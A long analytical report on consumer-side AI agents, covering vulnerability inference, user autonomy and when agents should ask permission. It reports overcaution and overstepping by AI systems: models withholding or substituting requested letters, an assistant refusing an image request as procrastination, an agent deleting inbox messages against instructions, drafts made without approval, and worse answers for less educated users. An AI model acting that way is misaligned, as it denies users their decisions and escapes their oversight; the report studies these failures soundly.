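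Even a strong signal can have several causes. People with dementia were more likely than others to miss bill payments up to six years before their diagnosis, according to KFF Health News' *Trouble Managing Money May Be an Early Sign of Dementia*. But people also miss payments because they have no money, are disputing the bill, or have lost the husband who used to pay it. The right response to a missed bill might therefore be debt advice, a reminder, a complaint or a doctor's appointment. *Combodied Agents* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the similar example of an older person who misses a dose of medicine. The person may have forgotten, be confused, have side effects or be refusing the drug, and a reminder helps with only some of these.

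The case for inferring a person's problems anyway is that many people won't disclose them. Someone in debt may be ashamed, and someone in the early stages of dementia may not know that anything is wrong. An agent that noticed the signs could suggest a benefits check or a call to the supplier before the arrears grew.

But the inference also creates a sensitive record where none existed. A lender or insurer might want it, a thief could use it, and a seller could use it to pick the moment when she was easiest to persuade. The agent can also leak the information in its ordinary work. If it asks a supplier to move her payment date to the day after her disability benefit arrives, the supplier may learn about the disability. *InferPriv* (2026) tests for such leaks by giving an assistant a user's everyday memories, including sensitive ones about health, religion or finances, and asking it to write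 a routine message that doesn't require the sensitive ones. The benchmark then checks whether the message contains clues to them.

European data protection law offers some protection by restricting the use of sensitive data, such as health data, more tightly than the use of most other personal data. In 2022, the EU's Court of Justice held that these restrictions also cover data that reveal sensitive facts indirectly. They may therefore apply to a provider even if the user never mentioned an illness.

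People don't necessarily mind an assistant guessing things about them. Monteiro and colleagues showed 18 regular ChatGPT users 215 inferences drawn from their own chats. The users rated 77% of these as accurate, and their average comfort was about 4 out of 5. They found about 10% both wrong and uncomfortable. One participant objected that the system had treated a single request as a habit. Comfort varied much more with who might use the inferences, from 3.75 for the AI company to 2.34 for third parties that would act on them. An agent that passes its conclusions to other companies' tools could therefore lose the goodwill that users give the assistant they chose. The participants were all under 55 and knew AI well, so the study is a poor guide to how the widow would react, let alone someone in the early stages of dementia.

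### When most of the flags are wrong

Suppose 10% of an agent's users are in difficulty. A detector catches 80% of them, and wrongly flags 10% of everyone else. For every 100 users, the results are:

| | In difficulty | Not in difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 8 | 9 |
| Not flagged | 2 | 81 |

The detector classifies 89 of the 100 people correctly, but 9 of the 17 it flags are not in difficulty. This happens because the 10% error rate applies to the 90 people who are not in difficulty, a much larger group than the 10 who are.

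The result depends heavily on how common the problem is. About half of UK adults have a characteristic of vulnerability on the FCA's broad measure. If the detector were looking for something this common, with the same error rates, it would flag 450 people in every 1,000, 400 of them correctly. For a condition that affects one person in 100, it would flag 107 people in every 1,000, only 8 of them correctly. An agent looking for early dementia among users of all ages would be much closer to the second case.

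The nine people flagged by mistake may get an agent that talks down to them, hides a complicated tariff that would have saved them money, or holds up an urgent payment. The label may also stay on file after the agent has stopped acting on it. The two people the detector misses get the standard service, and may miss a deadline because they can't face a form. If the provider relies on the detector and stops asking everyone whether they need help, these two could be worse off than if it didn't exist.

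Whether a provider should act on a flag depends on what it plans to do. Across the 17 flagged people, a response does more good than harm only if eight times the benefit to a person in difficulty exceeds nine times the harm to a person who isn't. Offering to phone easily meets this condition, because an unwanted offer wastes only a few seconds. Freezing payments or alerting a relative might not. The provider can offer the cheapest kinds of help, such as plain wording and a phone line, to all 100 people without using the detector, which also avoids labelling anyone.

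A person who is wrongly flagged needs a way to find out why, but keeping the records needed to explain it creates a privacy problem. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop where 30 experts discussed how the logs that make an agent accountable can become a form of surveillance. A log showing why the agent suspected dementia would have to include the missed bills, odd purchases and late-night messages. The provider could limit who reads the log and how long it is kept, but deleting it immediately would leave the user with no record to challenge.

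### Worse answers for the people who need better ones

An accurate profile can still lead to worse service. In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) gave GPT-4, Claude Opus and Llama 3 multiple-choice questions, each preceded by a short biography of the user. On a test of common misconceptions, all three models were less accurate when the biography described someone with little education or weaker English. Claude also refused almost 11% of questions from less educated, non-native speakers, compared with under 4% when there was no biography, and many of its refusals to less educated users were condescending. The models are old and some of the biographies were caricatures, but the test resembles what an assistant with a memory does when it adds stored facts about a user to a new question.

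More recent work finds a gap in answer quality even when the prompt includes no biography of the user. In *Lost in Translation*, Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026) took real requests for writing help, mostly varied the fluency of the English, and sent 5,000 versions to 34 open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. The models didn't copy spelling mistakes, but when a request was poorly organised or used a limited vocabulary, the reply tended to share those weaknesses. Each one-point improvement in an aspect of fluency, on a four-point scale, raised the quality of the answer by 0.04 to 0.14 points out of five. Going from the worst to the best score on one aspect would therefore add about 0.1 to 0.4 points, and someone who struggles with several aspects would lose more.

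The effect is modest, and the AI judge that did the scoring agreed only moderately with human raters. The test also didn't include the strongest commercial models. Still, someone who asks an agent to write a complaint because their English is limited may get a worse complaint than a fluent speaker would. Using another language may help some people. *Multilingual Large Language Models do not comprehend all natural languages* (2026) found that models consistently did better in Spanish and Italian than in English, but it also raises concerns about speakers of smaller languages and those with non-Latin scripts.

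Advice that is good for most people can also be bad for the person who asked. Paying off the most expensive debt first is usually sensible, but not for someone who is about to lose their home over unpaid rent. Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025), in *Safe for Whom?*, had GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answer common questions about health and money. An AI judge scored the safety of each answer twice, first without any information about the user and then with a detailed profile. For highly vulnerable users, the profile lowered the score from 5 out of 7 ("safe") to 3 ("somewhat unsafe"). When the researchers added five facts about the user to the question, the score rose to almost 4.

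No human experts checked the judge, which may give any advice a lower score when it reads about debt and isolation. The direction of the result is still plausible, though it seems to conflict with the 2024 study, where information about the user made the answers worse. The difference probably comes from the questions, since the best way to deal with a debt depends on the person and the answer to a science question does not. A provider could test its agent for both problems by running the same questions with and without the user's profile, then checking that the facts stay the same and that the advice changes when the user's circumstances call for it.

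### When an old preference overrides a new wish

By June the widow may be happy to use an app and want the cheapest tariff, even if she can't ring the supplier. An agent that has spent six months learning the opposite could get in her way. *When History Overrides Intent* (Yang, 2026) tested this kind of conflict with six models. Over ten rounds of conversation, each model helped a simulated executive think through the removal of a senior employee. The executive then changed their mind and asked for a letter or announcement reflecting the new decision. Claude Sonnet 4.6 produced it in 4 of 45 runs and GPT-5.5 in all 45. When five of the models received the same requests without the earlier conversation, they complied every time, so the failures were due to the conversation history.

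In a second scenario, a founder decided to keep a company private and asked for an email telling the board. Only 9 of 90 responses carried out that decision. In another 36, the models complied in form only, writing an email that announced a pause or delay instead. In the remaining 45, they withheld the email.

Yang then tested whether people would notice such a switch. In an experiment with 360 participants and a scripted assistant, everyone chose to withdraw from a fictional investment and asked for a cancellation letter. Sixty received a letter that only suspended the investment, and 45 sent it. Eleven of those 45 said afterwards that they still wanted to cancel. The group that received the wrong letter found the assistant no pushier than the group that received the correct one did. Some participants may have changed their minds, since 43% of those who got the correct letter also ended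 up preferring suspension.

The experiments used history from a single conversation, not months of stored memories, and the executive gave the models no reason for the reversal. Even so, they suggest that a consumer-side agent should give the latest instruction priority over the profile and point out any conflict between them, rather than silently resolve it in the letter it writes. If the widow asks to cancel her broadband, the agent should not write a request to pause it, however much she used to value the connection. An exception is a rule that she set for her future self, such as an instruction to refuse gambling payments even if she later asks for one.

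### One agent, several people

Both studies of ChatGPT's memory treated each account as one person's, which may be wrong in a household. Suppose the widow's daughter borrows her tablet to look up care home fees and the early signs of dementia. The agent could add both searches to the mother's profile and start simplifying its messages to her, even though her memory is fine. The daughter might also open the memory summary and find out about a debt that her mother had kept from her. Zaman and Hoque list shared family devices among the ways stored health information could leak. The risk is much greater if the other person is an abusive partner and the agent has stored a note that the user is looking for a flat of her own.

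Separate sign-ins would help, and so would labelling each note with who supplied it, whom it concerns and who may read it. Neither works if a carer signs in with her mother's password. Ding and colleagues count consent and caregiver access among the unsolved problems of care agents, and a power of attorney settles only part of this. It may let the daughter pay the gas bill, but she doesn't need to read her mother's private messages to the agent to do that.

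## Does adaptation cost users their autonomy, or only their sense of it?

Adaptation can take away a user's autonomy, their sense of autonomy, both or neither. Autonomy means making choices based on one's own values and reasons, and the sense of autonomy is the feeling of doing so. The two usually go together, but an agent that knows its user well can make the choice itself and leave the feeling intact. Conversely, a user can be furious and feel they have lost control when the agent is doing exactly what they told it to do.

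The law gives little help in telling these cases apart. *Preserving Consumer Autonomy through European Union Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* observes that autonomy is central to EU consumer and data protection law but seems to have no proper definition there. Philosophers have defined autonomy in several ways.

### Endorsement, reasons and relationships

In the early 1970s Harry Frankfurt and Gerald Dworkin pointed out that people have desires about their desires. A smoker can want a cigarette and also wish she didn't. On their account, people are autonomous when they act on motives they endorse on reflection. *Consumer Choice and Autonomy in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (André, Carmon and colleagues, 2017) applies this to marketing algorithms. A recovering smoker who has often bought cigarettes will keep seeing advertisements for them, because the algorithm has a record of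 her purchases but not of her wish to stop. An agent that learns from behaviour also misses such wishes.

Endorsement is an imperfect test of autonomy because someone else can produce it. If an agent spends six months filling in every form for the widow and hinting that she would get them wrong, she may sincerely endorse leaving everything to it. John Christman proposed also looking at the history of a motive, and asking whether the person would reject it if she saw how she had come to have it.

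Other philosophers judge autonomy by whether a person responds to reasons. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza developed the best-known version of this test in the 1990s, mainly to explain moral responsibility. The widow passes it if she would choose a different tariff when she had a good reason to, such as learning that the supplier's phone line closes at noon. Someone who approves whatever appears on the screen fails, even if she is content, and so does someone whose agent keeps the relevant fact from her. But most people who renew a phone contract would struggle to meet this standard.

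*Autonomy by Design* (Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez, 2025) uses two conditions for autonomy that overlap with these accounts. People need the competence to make and carry out decisions, and the values behind those decisions have to be authentically theirs. The paper also holds that a person can lose autonomy in one domain and keep it in others. This view suits AI agents well because people tend to hand over one job at a time.

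On relational accounts, which Catriona Mackenzie and Natalie Stoljar brought together in a 2000 collection, people develop and exercise autonomy through their relationships. Some versions make the causal claim that other people can help someone decide for herself, as when a friend explains a letter to a widow. Stronger versions treat social position as part of autonomy, so a woman whose partner controls all the money lacks autonomy even if she says she is happy with the arrangement. The Mental Capacity Act 2005, which applies in England and Wales, contains something like the causal claim, since it says that nobody may treat a person as unable to make a decision until all practicable steps to help them have failed. An agent that reads a contract aloud, reduces it to two questions and waits until the morning for an answer could therefore give someone autonomy she would not have had alone.

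A helper can describe almost any takeover of a person's decisions as support. *Situating Vulnerability* (Xu, Ji and colleagues, 2026), a paper on chatbots that present themselves as caring companions, warns that the label "vulnerable" can license others to override a person's own account of what she needs. It proposes that the system respond to a situation, such as a user handing over consequential choices under pressure, and drop its assessment of vulnerability once the situation has passed.

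### Where the feeling of control comes from

Edward Deci and Richard Ryan's self-determination theory treats autonomy as a basic psychological need, along with competence and connection to other people. By autonomy they mean acting willingly, which is compatible with depending on others. Under their theory, delegation should feel bad when the user didn't want to delegate, but it need not feel bad otherwise.

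When people feel that someone is taking a freedom away, they try to get it back, sometimes to their own detriment. Jack Brehm described this response, called reactance, in 1966. André and colleagues report an experiment by Rom Schrift and others who told participants that a computer program could predict their choices from their preferences. The participants then chose options they liked less. Others were told only that the program could measure how consistent their choices were with their preferences, and they stuck with their favourites. If an agent tells the widow it knows which tariff she will pick, she might reject the right one.

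A little control can be enough to restore people's sense of autonomy. Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues asked people to forecast students' test results and let them choose between their own forecasts and those of a statistical model. About a third chose the model when they had to accept its forecasts unchanged, compared with about three-quarters when they could adjust each one slightly. In *Consumers and Artificial Intelligence*, Puntoni, Reczek and colleagues conclude that designers can protect people's confidence in their own abilities by leaving them a small amount of control. This is good advice when the model is better than the person. But small adjustments would presumably make people just as comfortable with a bad model, and a provider could allow them without giving users any say over what matters.

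The feeling of autonomy may still be worth protecting for its own sake. In a 1976 experiment by Ellen Langer and Judith Rodin, nursing home staff told some residents that they were responsible for their own well-being and gave them a plant to look after. Staff told other residents that the staff were responsible for them, and watered their plants for them. The first group became more alert and active. The study compared two floors of a single home, so some other difference between the floors may have mattered. It also gave the first group some real control along with the feeling of it, so it can't show which one helped.

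### Four combinations of real and felt autonomy

| | The user feels in control | The user doesn't feel in control |
|---|---|---|
| **Has autonomy** | The widow sets her conditions, compares two tariffs and picks one. | A man's agent refuses a gambling deposit, as he told it to last month. |
| **Lacks autonomy** | A woman picks one of three broadband deals, unaware that her agent hid the cheaper ones because of a wrong guess about her. | A man discovers that his agent has moved his savings without asking him. |

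The man with the savings will complain, so his provider at least has a chance to put things right. The woman choosing broadband won't, because nothing seems wrong to her. She chose the deal herself and may even endorse her motive of getting a decent one, but she couldn't take into account that there were cheaper deals.

The fact that the agent shaped the widow's options does not by itself mean that she lacks autonomy, because every shortlist leaves things out. Her agent dropped the tariffs that wouldn't work with her meter, and she would hardly have wanted to see them. Whether an omission undermines her autonomy depends on whether she would accept the reason for it if she saw it. Anyone would accept that a tariff doesn't work with their meter. But she might not accept the agent's guess that she would pay £32 a year to avoid a website, and the only way to find out is to ask her.

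In Yang's experiment with the investment letter, most people who asked for a cancellation but got a suspension sent it anyway, and found the assistant no pushier than usual. Four other versions of the assistant questioned the decision openly or asked permission to give an opinion. People felt that these versions were trying much harder to change their minds, rating them 3.9 to 4.6 on a seven-point scale, compared with about 2.5 for the assistants that simply produced a letter. Only 47% to 61% of the people who used one of these four versions sent a letter, compared with 88% of those who got the right letter straight away. All the letters sent by people who used the four versions were cancellations.

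A provider that judged its agents by how pushy they seemed would therefore have preferred the assistant that swapped the letters. The money was fictional, so participants had less reason to read closely than someone closing a real account.

With gambling blocks, customers may feel less autonomous than they are. Several British banks let customers block gambling payments, and Monzo, which introduced its block in 2018, made customers wait 48 hours before they could remove it. A customer who wants to gamble during the wait may well feel that the bank is overruling him, but on the endorsement account it is carrying out his own decision. INSEAD Knowledge's *Consumer Autonomy Violations and Coming AI Backlash* takes a similar view of such commitments, provided that companies let people accept, reject or delay them.

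Two of the public posts that Yang collected show how much the user's permission matters. A programmer who wanted to learn had told an assistant at the start of a project not to write complete code. When he later asked for a complete piece of the program, it refused, and he was delighted. Another user asked for one more image and said it would be the last. The assistant listed the day's earlier "final" attempts, called the request procrastination and refused to help. It may well have been right, but this user had not asked it to stop him or her from procrastinating.

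A standing instruction can also become outdated. The man may have set up his block during a bad month and have a sensible reason to lift it a year later. If he can't lift it, he is governed by his past self, which is hardly better than being governed by an agent. A two-day delay is a decent compromise because a craving will often pass in that time, while a considered change of mind should last.

### What people want to hand over

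de Bellis and Johar (2020), in *Autonomous Shopping Systems*, call perceived loss of control perhaps the best-documented barrier to letting a machine do one's shopping. They draw on 30 interviews and four focus groups in China, Switzerland and the United States, in which people discussed a system that would buy their groceries and prepare their food. The researchers had picked people who were open to innovation, so others are probably warier. But these were reactions to a description, and people may feel differently once the shopping has arrived on time for a month.

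The loss also depends on what the task means to the person. In field studies and experiments for *Meaning of Manual Labor Impedes Consumer Adoption of Autonomous Products*, de Bellis, Johar and Poletti found that people who find meaning in manual work rate autonomous products lower and adopt them less. Stressing that the time saved could be spent on other meaningful activities reduced the effect. Simona Botti and Ann McGill similarly found that people enjoyed a product bought for pleasure more when they had chosen it themselves than when an expert had chosen it for them, but that it made little difference who chose practical purchases. An electricity contract is a practical purchase, so people probably lose little enjoyment when someone else chooses it.

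More recent research on AI agents fits this pattern. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) surveyed 289 American adults who had used AI. Each rated nine of 45 scenarios, one from each of nine areas of life. People were more willing to automate communication and travel than physical health, mental health or professional work. Those who trusted the agent or expected to save money wanted more automation, and those who feared losing personal fulfilment wanted less. In their own words, many said they were happy for the agent to do most of the work as long as they stayed involved or had the final say. *Preference Is Not Permission* (2026) cites a survey of 25,590 people in which 74% would delegate routine shopping tasks but only about one in ten would let an agent complete a purchase by itself.

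These surveys measure what people say about imagined agents. In a 2025 experiment by Gaole He and colleagues, 248 people worked with an AI agent on everyday tasks such as booking flights and making payments. The agent did well when it had a good plan and the user stepped in where necessary. But people also tended to trust plans that merely looked plausible, and having the final say is less useful to someone who can't tell those plans from good ones.

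Sometimes people don't want the final say. Botti, Kristina Orfali and Sheena Iyengar interviewed French and American parents whose babies had died in intensive care after life support was withdrawn. In France the doctors had made that decision, while in the United States the parents had. André and colleagues report that the French parents coped better with their grief and felt less guilt, though some wished they had been more involved. Many of the American parents were angry that the hospital had made them choose. Families weren't randomly assigned to countries, and the two countries differ in many ways besides who decides. Still, the study gives strong reason not to assume that more choice always helps someone in distress.

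### Disempowerment in 1.5 million conversations

The largest study of lost autonomy in real AI use comes from Anthropic, which makes Claude, and two outside institutions. In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma, McCain and colleagues analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They count a person as disempowered to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgments aren't authentically theirs, or their actions don't fit their values. The definition covers actions others take on the person's behalf. If the widow only wants her bill corrected and the agent sends a furious complaint in her name, she is disempowered even if the complaint gets the bill corrected.

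The researchers could seldom tell from a transcript what someone really values, so they mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. One Claude model filtered out irrelevant conversations and another rated the rest from "none" to "severe". Over 95% of its ratings fell within one level of a human's. Severe potential to distort beliefs appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Severe cases of users handing over their moral judgments or value-laden actions were rarer. The rates depended heavily on the subject. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with under 1% for software development.

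About one conversation in 300 showed signs of severe vulnerability, such as a mental health crisis, or bereavement and financial collapse at the same time. Conversations with higher vulnerability ratings were more likely to have disempowerment potential, and more likely to be ones in which harm seemed to have occurred. This is only a correlation, and the same model made both ratings from the same text. People in a crisis also talk more about relationships and health, where the rates are higher for everyone. Vulnerability itself probably makes some difference, but the study doesn't show how much.

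In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential got a thumbs up more often than average, as did those in which the user had visibly taken up a false belief. Ratings fell well below average only when users had acted against their own values, and these users often said they regretted it. Some had sent a partner or relative messages that the AI had drafted, then written back to the AI that "it wasn't me". User ratings therefore seem to reflect a loss of autonomy once the user has noticed it, and are useless or misleading before then.

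These rates are hard to apply to consumer-side agents. The study looked at single conversations, so it couldn't follow someone who handed over a little more each month. Its scale also rates a user as severe for outsourcing "many decisions and actions across domains", so the widow might well get that rating if an agent ran her bills, appointments and benefit claims as intended. Sharma and colleagues accept that deferring to someone isn't disempowering in itself, and that safety should come first when a user is in acute crisis. Their results are more worrying for an agent that drafts a letter to an estranged brother about the inheritance than for one that compares standing charges.

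### Losing the skill

Delegation can also gradually reduce people's autonomy by leaving them unable to do the task themselves. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies at four Polish centres before and after doctors there began using AI to spot growths. In procedures done without AI, doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients before the change and 22.4% after it. The drop is large, though the patients or the workload may also have changed. Buijsman and colleagues collect similar evidence from other fields. Finance workers reported knowing less about their customers' data as they relied more on AI, and students who had written good feedback with AI prompts wrote shorter and more generic comments once the prompts were removed.

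None of these people were managing a household, and the closest evidence comes from couples. Adrian Ward and John Lynch found in 2019 that partners who handled the money knew more about finance the longer the relationship had lasted, while the other partners did not. The husband's help had kept the widow from learning to choose a tariff, so she had no such skill to lose.

Many lost skills don't matter. Sharma and colleagues don't count it as disempowerment when people who have GPS can no longer navigate by the stars. Buijsman and colleagues likewise see little wrong with a programmer who writes less code alone if they produce better code with AI. They worry about users losing the ability to judge decisions. A wrong recommendation from an AI system is harder to spot than a broken shovel because it looks much like a right one. The user needs some skill to notice the error, and may have stopped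 practising that skill because the agent was usually right.

To be reasonably safe, the widow needs to know who supplies her energy, when the contract ends and roughly what she should be paying, but she doesn't need to become an expert. She should have this information on paper in case the agent stops working. The agent could also offer to take her through the calculation once a year. This winter would be a bad time to insist on it, but by next winter she might want to know how it works. An agent that adapts well should be able to reduce its help as well as increase it.

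### People have always relied on advisers

An obvious reply is that we don't usually think people lose their autonomy by hiring an accountant. They choose the accountant, say what they want, and get on with other things. If adaptation makes an agent more like a good accountant, who knows the client and doesn't ask the same question twice, it is hard to see what autonomy the user has lost.

This is right about delegation as such. Sharma and colleagues say much the same about doctors, who have great power over what patients believe and do but are mostly safe to rely on because their training and professional ethics restrain them. Whether agent providers are under comparable restraints is a question about whose interests they serve. But even with a perfectly loyal provider, an agent would differ from an accountant in ways that matter here. An accountant deals with one part of a client's life,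 a few times a year, and charges enough that the client thinks about what to ask for. An agent is cheap and always available, and could handle the tax return, the tariff and the letter to the brother in one afternoon. If it tends to steer cautious people towards fixed tariffs, it will do the same with a million other users, whereas a million clients of different accountants would get mixed advice.

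The reply also overstates how safe human help is. The widow relied for decades on an adviser who knew her well and cared about her interests. When he died, she couldn't face a letter from the gas company.

### When the trade-off is real

Help conflicts much less with autonomy when the user never wanted to do the task. The widow doesn't express anything about herself by comparing standing charges. If the agent applies her conditions, shows her what it left out and lets her change her mind, she makes fewer choices and has more energy for the ones she cares about. She is then at least as autonomous as before on any of the philosophical accounts, and clearly better off than if she had left the letter in the drawer and let the supplier choose for her.

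Adaptation does conflict with autonomy when people work out what they want by choosing. André and colleagues describe research on American voters who believed that a policy's content should count for more than the party behind it, but who mostly followed the party. When researchers asked them to reflect on that belief, they gave the content more weight. An algorithm trained on their earlier votes would have recommended the party's position every time. The widow may face a similar choice when she decides whether to stay in the house. Her agent could estimate the running costs and find out what smaller places rent for, but if it ranks the options by what she has liked before, it will rely on preferences from when she was married, which may have changed.

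The loss of autonomy is also real for people who can't check the agent's work and find its questions distressing. Someone in the middle stages of dementia may be calmer and better off if the agent pays the bills and asks her nothing, even though she then has very little control over her money. Support can delay this loss but may not prevent it. The best remaining guide is what she said she wanted while she could still weigh the decision. That makes her case resemble the gambler's, except that she may not remember giving the instruction and can't use a two-day delay to reconsider it.

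## When should the agent act, and when should it ask?

Most people need an agent that asks them about some things but not everything. The widow wants a say before anyone signs her up for a year-long contract, but she hardly needs to approve every tariff page the agent reads. People can give an agent more authority for some kinds of task than for others, and can change this when their circumstances change.

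### From suggestion to standing permission

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, treat an agent's autonomy as a design choice that is separate from its ability. They describe five levels, named after the role that each leaves to the user. (Here the "operator" is the user, whereas on the DRCF's scale it is the agent.) For the energy contract, the levels might look like this:

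| Level | User's role | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | She looks for tariffs herself, and the agent explains terms when she asks. |
| 2 | Collaborator | The agent collects tariffs while she rings two of the suppliers. |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent runs the search and checks her preferences along the way. |
| 4 | Approver | The agent picks a tariff and needs only a yes from her before it signs. |
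| 5 | Observer | The agent switches her every winter. She can read a log or turn it off. |

A standing permission, such as "switch me whenever it saves £50 a year", falls between the last two levels, because she approves a rule once instead of approving each switch. Rida (2025) adds in *When an AI Agent Says ‘I Agree,’ Who’s Consenting?* that once an agent signs contracts in the user's name, the seller needs a way to check what the user has authorised. The EU's new digital identity wallet could hold a statement that the agent may spend up to €100 on her behalf.

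In Britain, the FCA's *The Mills Review* predicts that consumer finance will move from occasional decisions by people to services that act for them continuously. Ashfords' *When an AI agent makes the wrong payment, who carries the loss?* notes that the government consulted in July 2026 on whether the existing rules on consent to payments need to change for agents.

### Limits that hold when the agent goes wrong

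Telling an agent to ask first doesn't guarantee that it will. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting. The agent started deleting messages from her inbox anyway and didn't stop when she told it to. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), a taxonomy of agent failures, found a similar pattern among agents with little autonomy. In 25 of the 42 incidents where intervention failed, the agent carried on or made things worse after the user objected.

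A limit is therefore safer if something other than the agent enforces it. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, a specification for payments by agents, takes this approach. The user approves a set of constraints, such as a maximum price, on a screen that no language model controls. The agent puts together a purchase, and the merchant and the payment companies use ordinary code to check it against the constraints. The protocol recommends that each permission expire as soon as the agent has had time to finish the task. It also produces signed receipts that can serve as evidence in a dispute.

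For *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) tried five consumer products in May and June and found problems with how they handled permissions. Claude sometimes created an email draft without asking, even though they had chosen the "Needs approval" setting, and a user couldn't have discovered this from the settings page. They found no way within Claude Cowork to withdraw its access to a folder, and no way to set permissions for the remote browser in ChatGPT's agent mode. The companies may have fixed these problems since.

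A spending cap should apply to the whole commitment, including any exit fee. The widow's cheaper tariff costs £762 a year, but the direct debit is only about £64 a month, so a £100 cap on single payments would let the agent sign the contract without asking.

Reversible actions need similar care. British consumers can usually cancel a contract they made online within 14 days, but this right does little for someone who doesn't open the confirmation email. The agent could check the contract again on day ten, or remind the consumer in a single sentence that she can still cancel. A log helps her, or someone she trusts, work out what happened, but it doesn't reverse the action.

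Finally, she needs a named person to ring. Jenkins and colleagues argue that effective oversight requires the power to intervene, enough information to understand the situation, the authority to act and a procedure to follow. By that standard, a helpline worker who can see the payment but can't stop it doesn't provide effective oversight.

### A rule for asking

The DRCF wants clear thresholds for when an agent must seek approval. One way to set them is to compare what a question is likely to save with what it costs the user. Suppose the agent has picked a tariff and could either sign now or ask first, and let:

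- p be the chance that its choice is wrong for the user;
- L be the loss if it is wrong;
- d be the chance that the user would catch the error if asked;
- c be the cost of being asked, in time, effort and worry.

If the agent signs without asking, the expected loss is p × L. If it asks, the user still misses some errors, so the expected loss is (1 − d) × p × L, and the user also bears the cost c. Asking pays when the second total is lower than the first, which simplifies to:

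d × p × L > c

Here is the rule applied to two invented users:

| | Rested user | Exhausted user in debt |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a wrong choice (p) | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Loss if wrong (L) | £40 | £200 |
| Chance of catching it (d) | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Cost of being asked (c) | £1 | £4 |
| Expected loss if the agent doesn't ask | £2 | £10 |
| Expected saving from asking | £1.80 | £3 |
| Remaining loss plus cost if it does ask | £1.20 | £11 |

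The agent should ask the rested user, because the question saves £1.80 and costs £1, but not the exhausted user, for whom it saves £3 and costs £4. That leaves the exhausted user with an expected loss of £10, five times what the rested user faced before being asked.

Used by itself, the rule gives agents the most freedom with the people who are least able to check them. With these figures, the agent would ask the rested user about any choice that could cost more than about £22, but would ask the exhausted user only above about £267. The better conclusion is that confirmation isn't enough to protect the exhausted user and the provider should change the other numbers, though a provider could instead cite the rule to justify leaving this user with an unsupervised agent.

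Making the action easy to undo lowers L. If a cooling-off period and a second check by the agent cut the cost of a mistake from £200 to £20, the expected loss falls from £10 to £1 without the user being asked anything. Human help raises d. An adviser who caught 90% of errors would prevent £9 of the £10 loss, so the help is worthwhile if the adviser's time costs less than £9.

The agent can also lower p by asking for a fact instead of an approval. The widow might not notice that a table of tariffs is based on the wrong electricity use, but she can easily say how many people live in her house.

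In a long task, it also matters when the agent asks. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) modelled when an agent should stop for confirmation so that the user reaches a correct result as quickly as possible. They tested the model with 48 people who supervised agents and corrected the agents' mistakes. Compared with a single check at the end, checks along the way cut the time by about 14%, and 81% of participants preferred them. The widow's agent should likewise confirm her electricity use before it compares 40 tariffs. But saving time is a poor goal when the user would approve a wrong result.

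### What the rule leaves out

The rule leaves out the mistakes that asking can cause, since a tired or suspicious user may turn down a good choice. If the rested user wrongly rejects 6% of correct choices and loses £20 each time, the expected cost of asking rises by about £1.14, which is enough to make asking a bad idea.

It also treats each question as independent. If people check less carefully the more often an agent asks, a trivial question at ten o'clock makes them less likely to catch a serious error at eleven. The downside of asking a question therefore includes its effect on how carefully people answer every later one.

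The agent's own estimate of p will be least reliable when it has misunderstood the user, and a provider that wants to advertise an effortless service has a reason to set c high. Expected loss can also obscure how serious the worst outcome would be. A 5% chance of losing £200 is an expected loss of £10, but for someone with £150 until payday it is a 5% chance of missing the rent.

Most importantly, the rule leaves out the value of deciding for oneself. We could add a term v for this, so that the agent should ask when d × p × L + v exceeds c. For a gas tariff, v is probably close to zero. If the widow is deciding whether to sell her house, v is large, and the agent should leave the decision to her even if it could predict her answer perfectly. v may be negative when choosing is a burden, as it seems to have been for many of the American parents whose babies were in intensive care. Nobody can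 measure v reliably, so it makes more sense to list the decisions that users should always make themselves than to calculate v each time.

### How carefully people check

The best evidence on how well people catch errors comes from programmers, who regularly supervise agents. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment with 1,053 paid testers and the company's coding agent. Partway through each session, one of the agent's requests for permission showed a clearly dangerous command, and 13.6% of testers rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated checker blocked 89% of the same commands.

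Anthropic was arguing for replacing most approvals with that checker. The testers also weren't risking their own work, so people may be more careful in real life. But in ordinary use people still approve 97% of the agent's requests. Most of those requests are presumably harmless, so the high rate doesn't prove that people are careless. The loss of attention during a session is more worrying. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls it "approval fatigue". If p is 0.05 and c is £1, asking is worthwhile for losses above about £118 when d is 17%, but only above £400 when d is 5%.

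The same users reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes before it starts. A plan gives people more to disagree with than a single command, but the figure also suggests that they pay attention to a few large questions. The widow's agent could ask her to agree to "fixed for a year, with a phone line, for under £800" and then fill in the forms without stopping for her approval on every page.

In Yan's experiment, which is closer to consumer life, 113 American adults, none of them in the software industry, supervised a simulated agent through a day of email, travel and purchases. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the task required, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. People who had to approve every action blocked 60% of the actions that went beyond the task.

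Another group first wrote standing rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. For each, they could tell the agent to go ahead, ask, or never do it. This group's blocking rate was about 20 percentage points lower, and they reported feeling no less in control. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the unnecessary actions the agent asked about. The few "never" rules blocked all 31 unnecessary actions they covered.

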